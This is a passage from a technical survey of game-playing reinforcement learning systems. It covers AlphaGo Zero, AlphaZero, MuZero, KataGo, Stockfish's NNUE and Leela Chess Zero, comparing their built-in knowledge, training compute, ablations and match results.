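*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) correctly summarises the work as showing that "none of the human data was necessary". The evidence does not establish the stronger claim that human games held the earlier programs back. Master is some evidence against that claim, because it started from human games and still ended 1,119 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, stronger than any professional. Any limit imposed by its starting point must have been very high.

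### What AlphaGo Zero was still given

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that their program did use. It has four items.

1. The rules. The search uses them to work out the position after any sequence of moves, to find the legal moves and to score finished games. A game ends when both players pass, or after 722 moves.
2. Tromp–Taylor scoring, a formal version of the rules that can score any final position mechanically. Human scoring assumes that the players have settled their borders, and a beginner that plays at random has not.
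3. The shape of the board. The input is a 19 × 19 grid, and the network's structure matches it.
4. Symmetry. AlphaGo Zero uses rotated and reflected positions in training and search, as AlphaGo did. The input also shows the board from the side of the player to move, because the rules treat both colours alike apart from komi, the points White gets for moving second.

"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" also lists what AlphaGo Zero left out. The program had no hand-made patterns, and not even the standard rule against filling one's own eyes, which every earlier program had used. Its input was 17 planes, which showed each player's stones over the last eight positions and the colour to move. It needed the history because Go forbids repeating a position.

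The list is accurate but narrower than the knowledge checklist. Silver and colleagues count only what someone would have to replace to make the program learn a different game of the same kind. They therefore leave out MCTS and the residual network design that DeepMind took from image recognition. They also leave out the search settings, which DeepMind tuned with a network from a preliminary run and tuned again for the 40-day run with the network from the 3-day run. Each run began with random weights but with search settings tuned using earlier runs. Critics such as the psychologist Gary Marcus count the search and the network structure as built-in knowledge.

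### Copies outside DeepMind

DeepMind released neither its code nor its networks, so the evidence that others can make the method work comes from people who rebuilt it. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering (2019)* argues that attempts to copy the original AlphaGo had stalled because large collections of expert games were hard to get, and that AlphaGo Zero removed this obstacle. That is probably only part of the explanation, since the KGS records were public. Computing power was harder to get. Two days after the announcement, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, timed the network on a consumer graphics card. One training move would take him about 9.3 seconds, compared with DeepMind's 0.4. At 200 moves a game, the 29 million games would have taken his card about 1,700 years.

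Pascutto's answer was Leela Zero, an open-source program whose volunteers played the training games on their own computers over several years. David Wu (2019) found in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that Leela Zero's last networks were much stronger than those of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's program, when each searched the same number of positions, though Leela Zero's networks were twice as deep. Leela Zero had also trained partly on games played by ELF's networks, so it is not an entirely independent replication.

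Facebook's ELF OpenGo ran self-play on 2,000 GPUs and reached superhuman strength after 9 days of a 16-day run, which produced about 20 million games. Wu estimates that the run used roughly 74 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo mostly followed AlphaZero's simplified procedure, which uses each new network for self-play immediately, without the 400 test games AlphaGo Zero required. In a 12-hour trial with small networks on Facebook's hardware, a network trained this way beat one trained with AlphaGo Zero's procedure 100–0.

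ELF's best-known result is an early prototype's 20 wins out of 20 against four top-30 professionals. The team changed the code while training the prototype, so nobody can reproduce it. Twenty games is also a small sample. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) calculates that 20 straight wins support a true win rate of at least 83%, with 95% confidence. The final model came from a documented run, but the case for calling it superhuman depends on its being about 150 Elo stronger than the prototype.

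The copies therefore confirm that strong Go needs no human games, though at a cost few others could pay. They also reproduced one of the odder details of AlphaGo Zero's training, as ELF's agreement with professional moves levelled off at about 46% in the first tenth of training while its strength kept rising. However, Silver and colleagues report smooth progress, whereas ELF's strength swung up and down throughout training.

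ELF also had persistent trouble with ladders, which AlphaGo had received as an input. Tian and colleagues tested it on 100 ladder positions during training and found that it improved, slipped back and still made mistakes near the end. Searching four times as many positions helped but did not solve the problem. They suspect that convolutional networks, whose detectors look at small areas, are badly suited to a tactic that crosses the whole board, and so memorise particular cases. Giving ELF some knowledge of ladders would have greatly reduced what it had to learn about them.

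Their experiments do not include a run that starts from human games, so the copies leave the doubt about Master where it was.

### AlphaGo Zero's checklist

| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Master |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and simulator | yes, with Tromp–Taylor scoring | yes |
| Input features | 17 planes: stones over the last eight positions, colour to move | AlphaGo Lee's hand-made features |
| Network structure | one residual network for policy and value, 20 or 40 blocks, 256 filters per layer | the same design; size not stated |
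| Search procedure | MCTS without rollouts, in training and in play | the same, plus rollouts |
| Human game records | none | yes, for the supervised learning that came before self-play |
| Rewards and training opponents | win or loss; the best version of itself so far | the same method; number of games not stated |

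## AlphaZero and MuZero: one method for several games, then without the rules

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but several parts of its design suited only Go. In December 2017 DeepMind released AlphaZero, which applies a more general version of the method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess, in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own). MuZero followed in 2019 and does not use the game's rules when it looks ahead.

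### What AlphaZero dropped

In the preprint, Silver and colleagues describe four changes from AlphaGo Zero.

- Board symmetry. AlphaZero does without rotated and reflected positions, even in Go. Chess lacks this symmetry, since pawns only move forward and castling differs on the two sides of the board.
- The test that picked the best network. AlphaZero updates one network continually and skips the 400 test games.
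- Tuning for each game. AlphaZero uses the same settings for all three games.
- The assumption that someone wins. AlphaZero's value is the expected result, with a draw counting as 0. If a player wins 30% of games from a position, draws 60% and loses 10%, the ideal v is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

The third change is smaller than it sounds. Unless the preprint specifies otherwise, AlphaZero uses AlphaGo Zero's settings, which had already been tuned on Go. The change also had exceptions. The preprint names only the random noise that AlphaZero adds to the move priors at the root. Silver, Hubert and colleagues' fuller paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in *Science* in December 2018, adds the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights.

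### What AlphaZero kept

The preprint has its own list of the domain knowledge in AlphaZero, with five items:

1. The inputs and outputs of the network are grids that match the board.
2. The search uses the exact rules to work out positions, recognise the end of a game and score it.
3. The rules also shape the encoding of positions (castling rights, repetitions, moves without progress) and of moves (how pieces move, promotions, shogi's drops).
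4. The typical number of legal moves sets the scale of the noise.
5. Chess and shogi games that exceed a maximum length, based on typical game length, count as draws. Overlong Go games get Tromp–Taylor scoring.

The third item is the most substantial. The chess input has 119 planes, compared with 17 for Go. For each of the last eight positions, 12 planes show the pieces and two show repetitions. Seven more give the colour to move, the move count, castling rights and the number of moves without progress. Shogi has 362 planes, partly because the input must include captured pieces.

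AlphaZero's chess network outputs a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves. These are 73 kinds of move from each of the 64 squares: 56 in straight or diagonal lines, 8 knight moves and 9 promotions to a piece other than a queen. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so more than 99% of the outputs correspond to illegal moves. The program sets the probabilities of those moves to zero and rescales the rest. AlphaZero therefore plays legal chess from its first game without its network having to learn how the pieces move.

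The exact encoding of moves seems to matter little. When Silver and colleagues replaced the grid of moves with a plain list for chess and shogi, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical. As with AlphaGo Zero, their list of built-in knowledge leaves out the search and the residual network.

### Training

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games (2017 preprint) | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
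| Training time in the preprint | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Training time in *Science* | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Time to pass an earlier champion (*Science*) | 4 hours | 2 hours | 30 hours |

The earlier champions were Stockfish, an open-source program that won the 2016 computer chess championship; Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion; and AlphaGo Lee.

The training times are short because 5,000 of Google's TPU chips generated the games. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip. Thirteen days of Go training is about 1.56 million chip-hours, close to the 1.5 million TPU-hours that *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports for the Go run.

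DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Plaat points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, so only the training method and the network's design carry over from game to game.

### Results

| Opponent | AlphaZero's result (*Science*) | Positions searched per second |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, chess | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 60,000 against 60 million |
| Elmo, shogi | won 91.2% of games | 60,000 against 25 million |
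| AlphaGo Zero, three-day version, Go | won 61% of games | |

AlphaZero's lead in chess was smaller than the score suggests. Counting each draw as half a point, it scored 57.5%, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. Its score against Elmo corresponds to a lead of about 400.

In Go, AlphaZero beat the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero but never played the 40-block version that had trained for 40 days, and Silver and colleagues say they did not try to match that effort. They take the 61% win rate as evidence that a general method can do as well as one that uses symmetry to get eight times the data. The result supports this, but the comparison was unequal. AlphaZero trained on twice as many positions per step, and in the preprint, where it won 60 games out of 100, it had played 21 million training games, compared with 4.9 million for AlphaGo Zero. Symmetry is probably still worth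 using in Go to save computing power.

AlphaZero searched a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, and this may have worked partly because the two searches handle mistakes differently. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, an efficient form of minimax, which assumes the best play on both sides. If the evaluation function badly overrates one position, minimax can carry that error up to the root. AlphaZero's MCTS averages many evaluations, so errors in different directions tend to cancel. Silver and colleagues offer this as a reason to pair neural networks with MCTS, though Stockfish's programmers later made a neural network work well with alpha-beta.

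Earlier programs had also learned chess, usually with more built-in knowledge. Giraffe (2015) reached the level of an international master by self-play, using maps of attacked and defended squares as input. Meep beat international masters in 13 of 15 games after self-play from random weights, but it had hand-made features. Both used alpha-beta search. AlphaZero used neither these features nor the specialised search.

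### The argument over the Stockfish match

The preprint reported a 100-game match in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Chess programmers objected to the conditions. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, printed a statement by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, who called the result "not particularly meaningful". He had several complaints:

- Each program had exactly one minute per move. Stockfish's programmers had worked hard on making it spend extra time at critical moments, and a fixed time made that work useless.
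- The version was a year old.
- It ran on 64 threads (parallel strands of computation), far more than anyone had tested properly.
- Its hash table, the memory in which it stores positions it has already searched, was much too small for that many threads.

The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) quotes another critic, Collados, who noted that most competitions give each player a fixed amount of time for the whole game. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero was running on a Google supercomputer, but it used one only for training and played the match on a single machine with four TPUs.

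For the *Science* paper, DeepMind played Stockfish again under different conditions. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish used the settings from the final of the 2016 championship.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
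| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Endgame tables | none reported | positions with up to six pieces |
| Stockfish version | 8 | 8, with a further match against a January 2018 version |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.5% |

Romstad had expected far more draws under normal conditions. The share of draws did rise, from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero still won clearly, but its lead fell from about 100 Elo points to 52. The original conditions had probably exaggerated its lead, although DeepMind had also retrained it between the matches, which may explain part of the change.

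Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, reports almost the same result against the newer Stockfish. When DeepMind gave Stockfish a strong opening book, Stockfish won a substantial number of games with White but still lost the match. AlphaZero chose its opening moves in that match partly at random to avoid repeating games, which also caused some of its losses, according to Silver and colleagues.

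The effect of hardware is harder to settle because no machine is fair to both programs. Stockfish cannot use TPUs, and AlphaZero would be very slow without them. The best evidence comes from matches in which AlphaZero had less time. It won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, but Stockfish came out ahead when it had thirty times as much as AlphaZero. Hardware could therefore have decided the match only if the four TPUs gave AlphaZero more than a tenfold advantage.

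Stockfish relied on a hand-made evaluation function like Deep Blue's, with weights that people and programs had tuned together. AlphaZero showed that a program could beat Stockfish without one. But the match compared two whole systems, as the one between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Lee had done, so it gives no reason to think that chess knowledge would have harmed AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues think some of Stockfish's techniques would probably improve their program, and say they left them out to study pure self-play.

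### How MuZero plans without the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to determine new positions, legal moves and when a game ends. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules in all three roles with a three-part neural network.

- The representation function h turns the current position and some of its history into a hidden state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t). In Go this is a stack of 256 grids of numbers, each the size of the board.
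- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a move, and produces the next hidden state along with a predicted reward: r, s¹ = g(s⁰, a).
- The prediction function f gives move probabilities and a value for any hidden state: p, v = f(s). It does the job of AlphaZero's network.

A hidden state doesn't have to look like a board, as long as f can make good predictions from it. To train the network, the program picks a position from a stored game and applies h. It then applies g five times, feeding in the moves played next in that game. After each step it compares p with the search probabilities recorded at the corresponding real position, and v with the final result. It uses the errors to adjust all three functions together. The correct next position is never a training target for g, so g has to learn whatever keeps the predictions accurate. For instance, it may keep track of which groups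 of stones are alive and lose the exact location of stones that no longer matter.

### One planning step

In this invented example, values run from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Suppose the search has made nine visits from the current position, six to move A and three to move B. Move A has a prior of 0.5 and an average value of 0.55. Move B has a prior of 0.3 and an average value of 0.60. The selection rule is the one from the first section, except that c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly with the number of visits.

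1. Select. A scores 0.55 + 1.25 × 0.5 × 3 / 7, or about 0.82. B scores 0.60 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 3 / 4, or about 0.88, so the search follows B to its stored hidden state s¹. There the opponent is to move, and the same rule picks a reply C that the search has not tried yet.
2. Expand. AlphaZero would now play C on a simulated board. MuZero computes s² = g(s¹, C) and stores it.
3. Evaluate. The prediction function gives p and v from s². Say v is 0.8 for the first player, who is to move again.
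4. Back up. B's average becomes (3 × 0.60 + 0.80) / 4 = 0.65, with four visits. For the opponent, C gets a value of 0.2.

If C were an illegal move, such as placing a stone on an occupied point, this procedure would not stop the search from exploring it. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the network quickly learns to give such moves almost no probability, because they never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same result.

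### What DeepMind still supplied

The official description of MuZero as playing "without rules" is true of the search but not of the whole system. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), in *MuZero*, include a chart of the knowledge each DeepMind program received, counting human data, domain knowledge and known rules, and MuZero has none of them. The following items were still there:

- A game program that knows the rules runs every self-play game, ends it and gives the final result.
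- At the root of each search, that program also supplies the legal moves, so MuZero never plays an illegal one.
- The inputs are still board-shaped, and so is the encoding of moves. In chess, eight planes show where a piece comes from, where it goes and what it promotes to.
- In chess the network sees the last 100 positions instead of eight, so that it can predict draws correctly. The draw for lack of progress depends on a long stretch of earlier moves, and someone who knew that rule had to choose the length.
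- In board games the search alternates between two players and treats whatever is good for one as bad for the other.

This is still much less than AlphaZero needed. MuZero needs an environment to act in, but a robot or a video game produces the results of each action without anyone writing them down. MuZero does not need a simulator that it can rewind and replay thousands of times per move.

### MuZero's results

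For board games, MuZero trained with 1,000 TPUs for self-play and 16 for updating the network. With both programs using 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, although its network had 16 residual blocks and AlphaZero's had 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the hidden states let MuZero build on earlier computation as the search goes deeper. The small lead in Go is weak evidence for this, since the two programs also differed in hardware and amount of training.

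The test of planning in Go is more informative, because a learned model's predictions could easily have diverged from the real game in long searches. MuZero had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, and DeepMind then gave it up to 10 seconds per move. Its strength grew almost exactly as AlphaZero's did with a perfect simulator.

DeepMind also trained MuZero on 57 Atari video games, which AlphaZero's method could not handle. The input was the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions, and the reward was the game's score. DeepMind scaled each result so that random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. MuZero's median was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best program, which does not plan ahead. MuZero scored higher than R2D2 in 42 of the games.

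The median does not show that MuZero failed completely in some games. It scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the human tester got 4,753 points, and 0.4 in *Venture*, where the human got 1,188. In *Montezuma's Revenge* a player must do many things right before earning any points. A program that starts with random actions almost never gets that far, so it has no rewards to learn from or to guide its search. In Go and chess, by contrast, every game ends in a result the program can learn from, however badly both sides play.

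Planning also helped less in Atari than in Go. MuZero's Atari scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move, presumably because its model of those games was less accurate than its model of Go.

### AlphaZero and MuZero on equal terms

DeepMind's own comparison of AlphaZero and MuZero used unequal network sizes and training budgets. In *MiniZero*, Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) trained both methods on one machine with four graphics cards, using small networks of three residual blocks. Each program played 600,000 games against itself, with 200 simulations per move, and trained for 60,000 steps.

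AlphaZero and MuZero ended up about equally strong in 9 × 9 Go, but AlphaZero was clearly better in Othello. Wu and colleagues suggest that Othello is harder to model because a single move can flip pieces all over the board. This fits the idea that knowing the rules helps most when positions change a lot from move to move, though two games are weak evidence.

Equal numbers of games and training steps also don't mean quite equal compute, because each MuZero training step has to run the dynamics function several times. Wu and colleagues compared algorithms at equal training time, but only AlphaZero and Gumbel AlphaZero, a variant designed to learn from very short searches. In Othello, the variant used two simulations per move instead of 200, played far more games in the same time, and finished about as strong as AlphaZero. The 800 simulations in DeepMind's runs may therefore have been more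 than the method needs, at least in small games.

### Making the training cheaper

One way to save compute is to vary the number of simulations per move during training. Wu and colleagues started the Gumbel variants at two simulations per move and raised the number to as many as 200 towards the end, keeping the total the same as with a constant 16. Early in training, the network's estimates are too poor to justify deep search. By the end, the programs with the rising schedule were stronger in both board games, but in Atari the schedule gave lower scores on average.

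AlphaZero begins every self-play game from the opening position, so it spends much of its time on positions it already plays well. Tsai and colleagues built a program that also starts games from positions with high regret, meaning that the search's evaluations from that point onward were far from the eventual result. A second network learns to find such positions, including ones that the search examined but that were never played. In 9 × 9 Go, 10 × 10 Othello and 11 × 11 Hex (a game of connecting two sides of a board), the program beat ordinary AlphaZero by an average of 77 Elo points.

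An older method, Go-Exploit, restarts from earlier positions without ranking them. By the same figures, it was about 12 points weaker than AlphaZero, so the choice of restart positions seems to matter. Neither the schedule nor the restarts use game-specific knowledge. All of these tests used small boards, and nobody has shown that the savings would be as large in a full 19 × 19 run.

### Search stayed built in

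*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two programs by where the search gets its model. People wrote AlphaZero's model, while MuZero learns its own, but people wrote the search in both. MuZero's designers chose the selection rule, the number of simulations and the use of visit counts as a training target, mostly carrying them over from AlphaZero.

An experiment on the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man* gives some idea of how much this contributes. Schrittwieser and colleagues kept the network's size and the amount of training the same, but removed the search and trained the program with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action. This version learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. Search also helps during play. In Go, giving a fully trained MuZero 50 seconds per move instead of a tenth of a second added more than 1,000 Elo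 points.

| | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and simulator | yes, in real games and in the search | in real games and for legal moves at the root; the search uses a learned model |
| Input features | 17 planes for Go, 119 for chess, 362 for shogi | similar for Go and shogi; the last 100 positions for chess; screen images and past actions for Atari |
| Network structure | one residual network, 20 blocks | three connected functions; 16 blocks each in the representation and dynamics functions for board games |
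| Search procedure | MCTS, 800 simulations per move in training | the same in board games; 50 simulations in Atari |
| Human game records | none | none |
| Rewards and training opponents | win, draw or loss; the latest version of itself | the same in board games; the game's score and no opponent program in Atari |

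## KataGo, Stockfish and Leela: adding knowledge and taking it out

DeepMind removed built-in knowledge from its programs while training them on thousands of chips, so its results don't show how much that knowledge helps someone with less hardware. Three open-source programs give a better idea of this. KataGo learned Go from scratch, but its author added some Go knowledge to save compute. Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero beat, replaced its hand-written evaluation with a neural network. Leela Chess Zero started as a copy of AlphaZero, and its programmers later gave its network a structure designed for chess.

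### The Go knowledge in KataGo

David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street trained KataGo for 19 days on at most 28 GPUs. Like AlphaGo Zero, it began with random play, saw no human games and learned from its own searches. Its network received 18 planes, about as many as AlphaGo Zero's 17, but half of them hold facts that a program works out from the position:

- Three planes mark stones whose group has one, two or three liberties.
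- Three planes mark stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, now and on each of the last two turns. One more marks moves that would catch the opponent's stones in a ladder.
- Two planes mark areas that are safe for one player even if the opponent makes any number of moves in a row. An algorithm can prove this.

The ladder planes supply exactly the help that Tian and colleagues thought ELF OpenGo had lacked.

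AlphaZero's value estimate learns only from each game's result. Wu trained KataGo's network to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board at the end, as well as the result. If the network expects a Black group in the corner to live, but the group dies and Black loses, training on the result alone lowers the value of Black's positions without showing which part of the board the network misjudged. The ownership targets give a separate correction for each of the 361 points, and the large ones are in that corner.

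The ownership error at each point is a cross-entropy, the same kind of error that AlphaGo Zero used for its policy. If the network gave White a 10% chance of owning a point that White ends up with, the error there is −log 0.1, or about 2.30. If it gave White 90%, the error is 0.11. Wu scaled these errors so that their average over the board has the same weight in training as the error in predicting the winner.

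The score also affects how KataGo plays. Its search adds a small bonus for a larger margin of victory, because Wu wanted the program to be useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* says the extra predictions serve only to speed up training, which is true of ownership but not of the score.

### Improvements that are not about Go

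Wu's other main changes would work in many games.

- Searches of different lengths. The policy learns best from long searches, while the value needs many games. KataGo searched thoroughly on a quarter of its turns (600 simulations at first, later 1,000) and briefly on the rest (100, later 200). It recorded only the thorough searches for training.
- Forced simulations. AlphaZero's random noise gets unlikely moves tried, but one bad estimate can end the trial. KataGo gives each move it tries at least √(2 × prior × simulations so far). A move with a prior of 0.05 gets about 8 simulations out of 600. The program then subtracts the extra simulations from the training target, so the policy doesn't learn to copy the noise.
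- Global pooling. A few layers compute the average and the maximum of each pattern detector's output over the whole board and pass them to every point. This makes up for the detectors' short reach.
- Predicting the reply. The network also predicts the opponent's next move.

### What each part was worth

Wu tested the techniques in training runs of about two days, leaving out one at a time. The last column shows how much more training a run needed to reach the same strength without the technique.

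| Left out | Kind | Elo lost | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches of different lengths | general | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Forced simulations and corrected targets | general | 53 | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | general | 176 | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the reply | general | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Ownership and score targets | Go | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Hand-made inputs and endgame shortcuts | Go | 161 | 1.55 times |

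Multiplying the gains from the individual techniques gives a saving of about 3.6 times for the general techniques and 2.6 times for the Go-specific ones, or 9.1 times overall. This assumes that the gains don't overlap, which can't be confirmed from these runs. Wu thinks 9.1 is probably too low, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the runs ended.

The two kinds are also hard to separate. Ownership is a Go concept, but Wu draws a general rule from it, that when a result is made up of smaller events, a network should learn to predict those events too. The last row combines liberties, ladders, safe areas and two shortcuts that end finished games sooner, so it doesn't show how much the ladder planes contribute on their own.

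KataGo's full run used about 1.4 GPU-years, compared with ELF OpenGo's 74, and its final network was the same size as ELF's. KataGo won between 239 and 254 games out of 400 in each of three matches against ELF. Wu estimates that KataGo reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 50 relative to ELF and at least 10 relative to Leela Zero. The techniques he tested in ablations account for only a factor of about 9 of the saving over ELF. He attributes some of the rest to engineering. He also started with a small network and enlarged it in steps, but did not test the effect of this separately.

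So the hand-made inputs were useful, but a modest amount of extra compute could replace them. If the factor of 1.55 held for the whole run, Wu would have needed about 43 GPUs instead of 28 to train as quickly without them. He concludes that AlphaZero's success without such features is "far from obsoleting them", which is fair at his budget, though DeepMind had enough compute to ignore a factor of 1.55.

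*Adversarial Policies* puts the training of KataGo's 2022 networks at over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times the original run's 513. A later section covers the blind spot it describes in those networks. Wu's ablations lasted only two days, so they cannot show whether the inputs still saved any computation at that larger scale. The ownership and score targets did keep helping until the end of those runs, when the programs were about as strong as human professionals.

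### Stockfish's fast network

After Stockfish lost to AlphaZero, its programmers kept improving its hand-written evaluation and its search. Version 11, the last major release before Stockfish added a neural network, was 150 Elo above the version that lost. That gain is well beyond AlphaZero's lead in the 2018 match, though the conditions differed.

Stockfish's alpha-beta search depends on evaluating tens of millions of positions a second on ordinary processors, so a conventional deep network would have been too slow. Yu Nasu introduced the efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE, for shogi in 2018, and Hisayori Noda adapted it to Stockfish the next year. NNUE relies on the fact that most chess moves change only one or two pieces.

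*Stockfish NNUE*, an archived wiki page, describes the 2020 network. The network's input has two halves, one for each king. Each input in the white half is on when the position contains a particular combination, such as a white king on e1 and a white knight on g1. Each half has about 41,000 inputs, but at most 30 are on at once, one for each piece other than the kings. Every input has 256 weights, and the first layer adds up the weights of the inputs that are on.

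When the knight moves from g1 to f3, the program subtracts the 256 weights for a knight on g1 and adds the 256 for a knight on f3. That takes 512 operations per half, whereas adding up the weights for all 30 pieces again would take 7,680. The program recomputes a half only when that half's king moves. The remaining layers have about 17,000 weights, compared with 10.5 million in the first layer.

The network cut the search speed roughly in half, but the program still became much stronger. *Stockfish's Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 93 Elo over 60,000 very fast games in August 2020, and 89 in a second test with more processors. A few days later the programmers used the hand-written function again for positions where one side was far ahead in material, because speed mattered more there than accuracy. This gained about 20 Elo.

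By July 2023 that advantage had nearly gone. *Next Chess Move's Remove classical evaluation* records three tests of 100,000 games each, in which removing the hand-written function lowered Stockfish's rating by between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo. The programmers thought the loss would probably shrink with more thinking time. The function made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code, and it had not supplied ideas for the network's inputs as they had hoped. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it. A second, smaller network took over the easily decided positions, until version 19 dropped that network too.

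### Stockfish's teacher

Much of the network's chess knowledge now comes from Leela. The first networks were trained on millions of positions evaluated by a search of moderate depth. The search was probably Stockfish's own, in which case the first networks learned from its hand-written evaluation function. In June 2021 the programmers switched to a network trained on positions from Leela's self-play, according to a Leela team announcement that Birchfield (2021) copied in *Leela data publicly available for use*. Stockfish 18's training data included over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, and version 19, released in September 2026, used hundreds of billions that a strong Leela network had rescored.

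Stockfish therefore gains knowledge that Leela learned through self-play, without having to repeat that self-play. It compresses the evaluations of a large, slow network into a small, fast one.

Stockfish's developers have meanwhile started adding chess concepts to the input. Version 18 added inputs that mark threatened pieces, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns while removing some redundant threat inputs. Each release gained up to about 45 Elo over the one before, but each also changed other things, so the inputs' share is unknown. The inputs probably help, even after 100 billion training positions, because the network is small. A deep network can work out threats in its inner layers, but Stockfish's has few layers and must run extremely fast.

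### The search rules people still write

Stockfish's search remains hand-made. Alpha-beta search without shortcuts would still examine far too many lines, so the program applies rules that sometimes discard a good move:

- Null-move pruning lets the opponent move twice in a row. If the position is still good enough, the program assumes that a real move would be too, and stops searching there.
- Futility pruning stops when the evaluation is better than the search needs by a safe margin, which grows with the remaining depth.
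- Razoring applies when the evaluation is far too low. The program then checks little more than captures.
- Late move reductions sort the moves by promise and search the later ones less deeply.

*Comprehensive Guide to Stockfish Search Development*, a weak source because it is anonymous, estimates that these rules reduce the effective number of moves per position from about 36 to between 1.35 and 1.7.

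The pruning rules add a great deal of strength. In January 2020, *Next Chess Move's Dev Builds » 20200110-0231* recorded a loss of about 50 Elo without one form of futility pruning and about 200 without the pruning of moves at shallow depth, twice what the neural network added seven months later. These figures can't simply be added together, because a rule's value depends partly on the rest of the search. The same futility rule had been worth only 30 Elo a year and a half earlier, and its value rose mainly because other parts of the search improved. According to the guide, programmers could also let the rule prune more deeply as the network's evaluations got better.

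Programmers propose a rule, then use test games to decide whether to keep it and what numbers to give it. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that over 10,000 candidate changes are tested a year on thousands of processor cores. The designers supply the form of the rules, but much of the rest is learned slowly from the results, so this is not knowledge in the sense of Deep Blue's chess books.

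### Leela's transformer

Leela Chess Zero, which Pascutto and Gary Linscott created, learns by AlphaZero's method, and its early networks were convolutional too.

Convolution fits chess poorly. A 3 × 3 detector sees only neighbouring squares, so information about a bishop on a1 needs seven layers to reach h8, which the bishop may attack in one move. Leela's programmers therefore changed to a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. It treats the 64 squares as 64 tokens, the units that a transformer processes. In each attention layer, every square collects information from all the others, in proportion to a score:

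score(i, j) = match(i, j) + b(i, j)

Here match(i, j) depends on the contents of squares i and j, and b(i, j) is a bias that depends on where the squares are. Without information about location, the network could not distinguish a neighbouring square from a distant one. Monroe and colleagues compared three ways to supply this information.

- The absolute method has no b and instead adds a learned vector to each square's token.
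- The relative method learns one b for each displacement, such as two files across and one rank up.
- Geometric attention bias computes all 4,096 values of b, one for each pair of squares, from a summary of the current position. Each attention head (one of several parallel sets of scores) gets its own set.

The bias can therefore change during a game. In one head of the large network, it covered many kinds of piece movement in the opening and mostly king moves in the endgame. The designers gave the network a place to store relations between squares but did not encode how the pieces move, so this is a milder kind of built-in knowledge than KataGo's ladder planes. They also made the network score each move by its starting and destination squares.

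Monroe and colleagues trained four small networks on the same stored Leela games.

| Method | Computation per position | Elo (± 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 210 million operations | 0 |
| Relative | 210 million | 40 |
| Geometric bias, smaller network | 131 million | −4 |
| Geometric bias | 228 million | 83 |

The network with geometric bias matched the absolute method using 62% of the computation. But these networks had at most 4 million weights, about a fiftieth as many as Leela's full transformer, and a larger network might learn more of the geometry without the built-in bias.

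At full size, Leela with a transformer of 191 million weights beat Leela with a convolutional network of 195 million by 112, 111 and 105 Elo at three time limits, each over 2,000 games on the same hardware. The lead hardly changed when both sides had four times as much time. The project had trained the convolutional network separately, so part of the gain may come from differences in training.

Search seemed to hide some of the difference. Without it, when each network played its most probable move, the transformer rated 278 points higher. These ratings come from a different set of opponents, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but the gap would be expected to shrink with search if search corrects many of the weaker network's mistakes.

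### Stockfish against Leela

The main contest between chess programs is the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), whose season ends in a 100-game final.

| Final | Winner | Runner-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season 27, January 2025 | Stockfish | Leela | 58.5–41.5 |
| Season 28, September 2025 | Stockfish | Leela | 57.5–42.5 |
| Season 29, April 2026 | Stockfish | Reckless | 59–41 |

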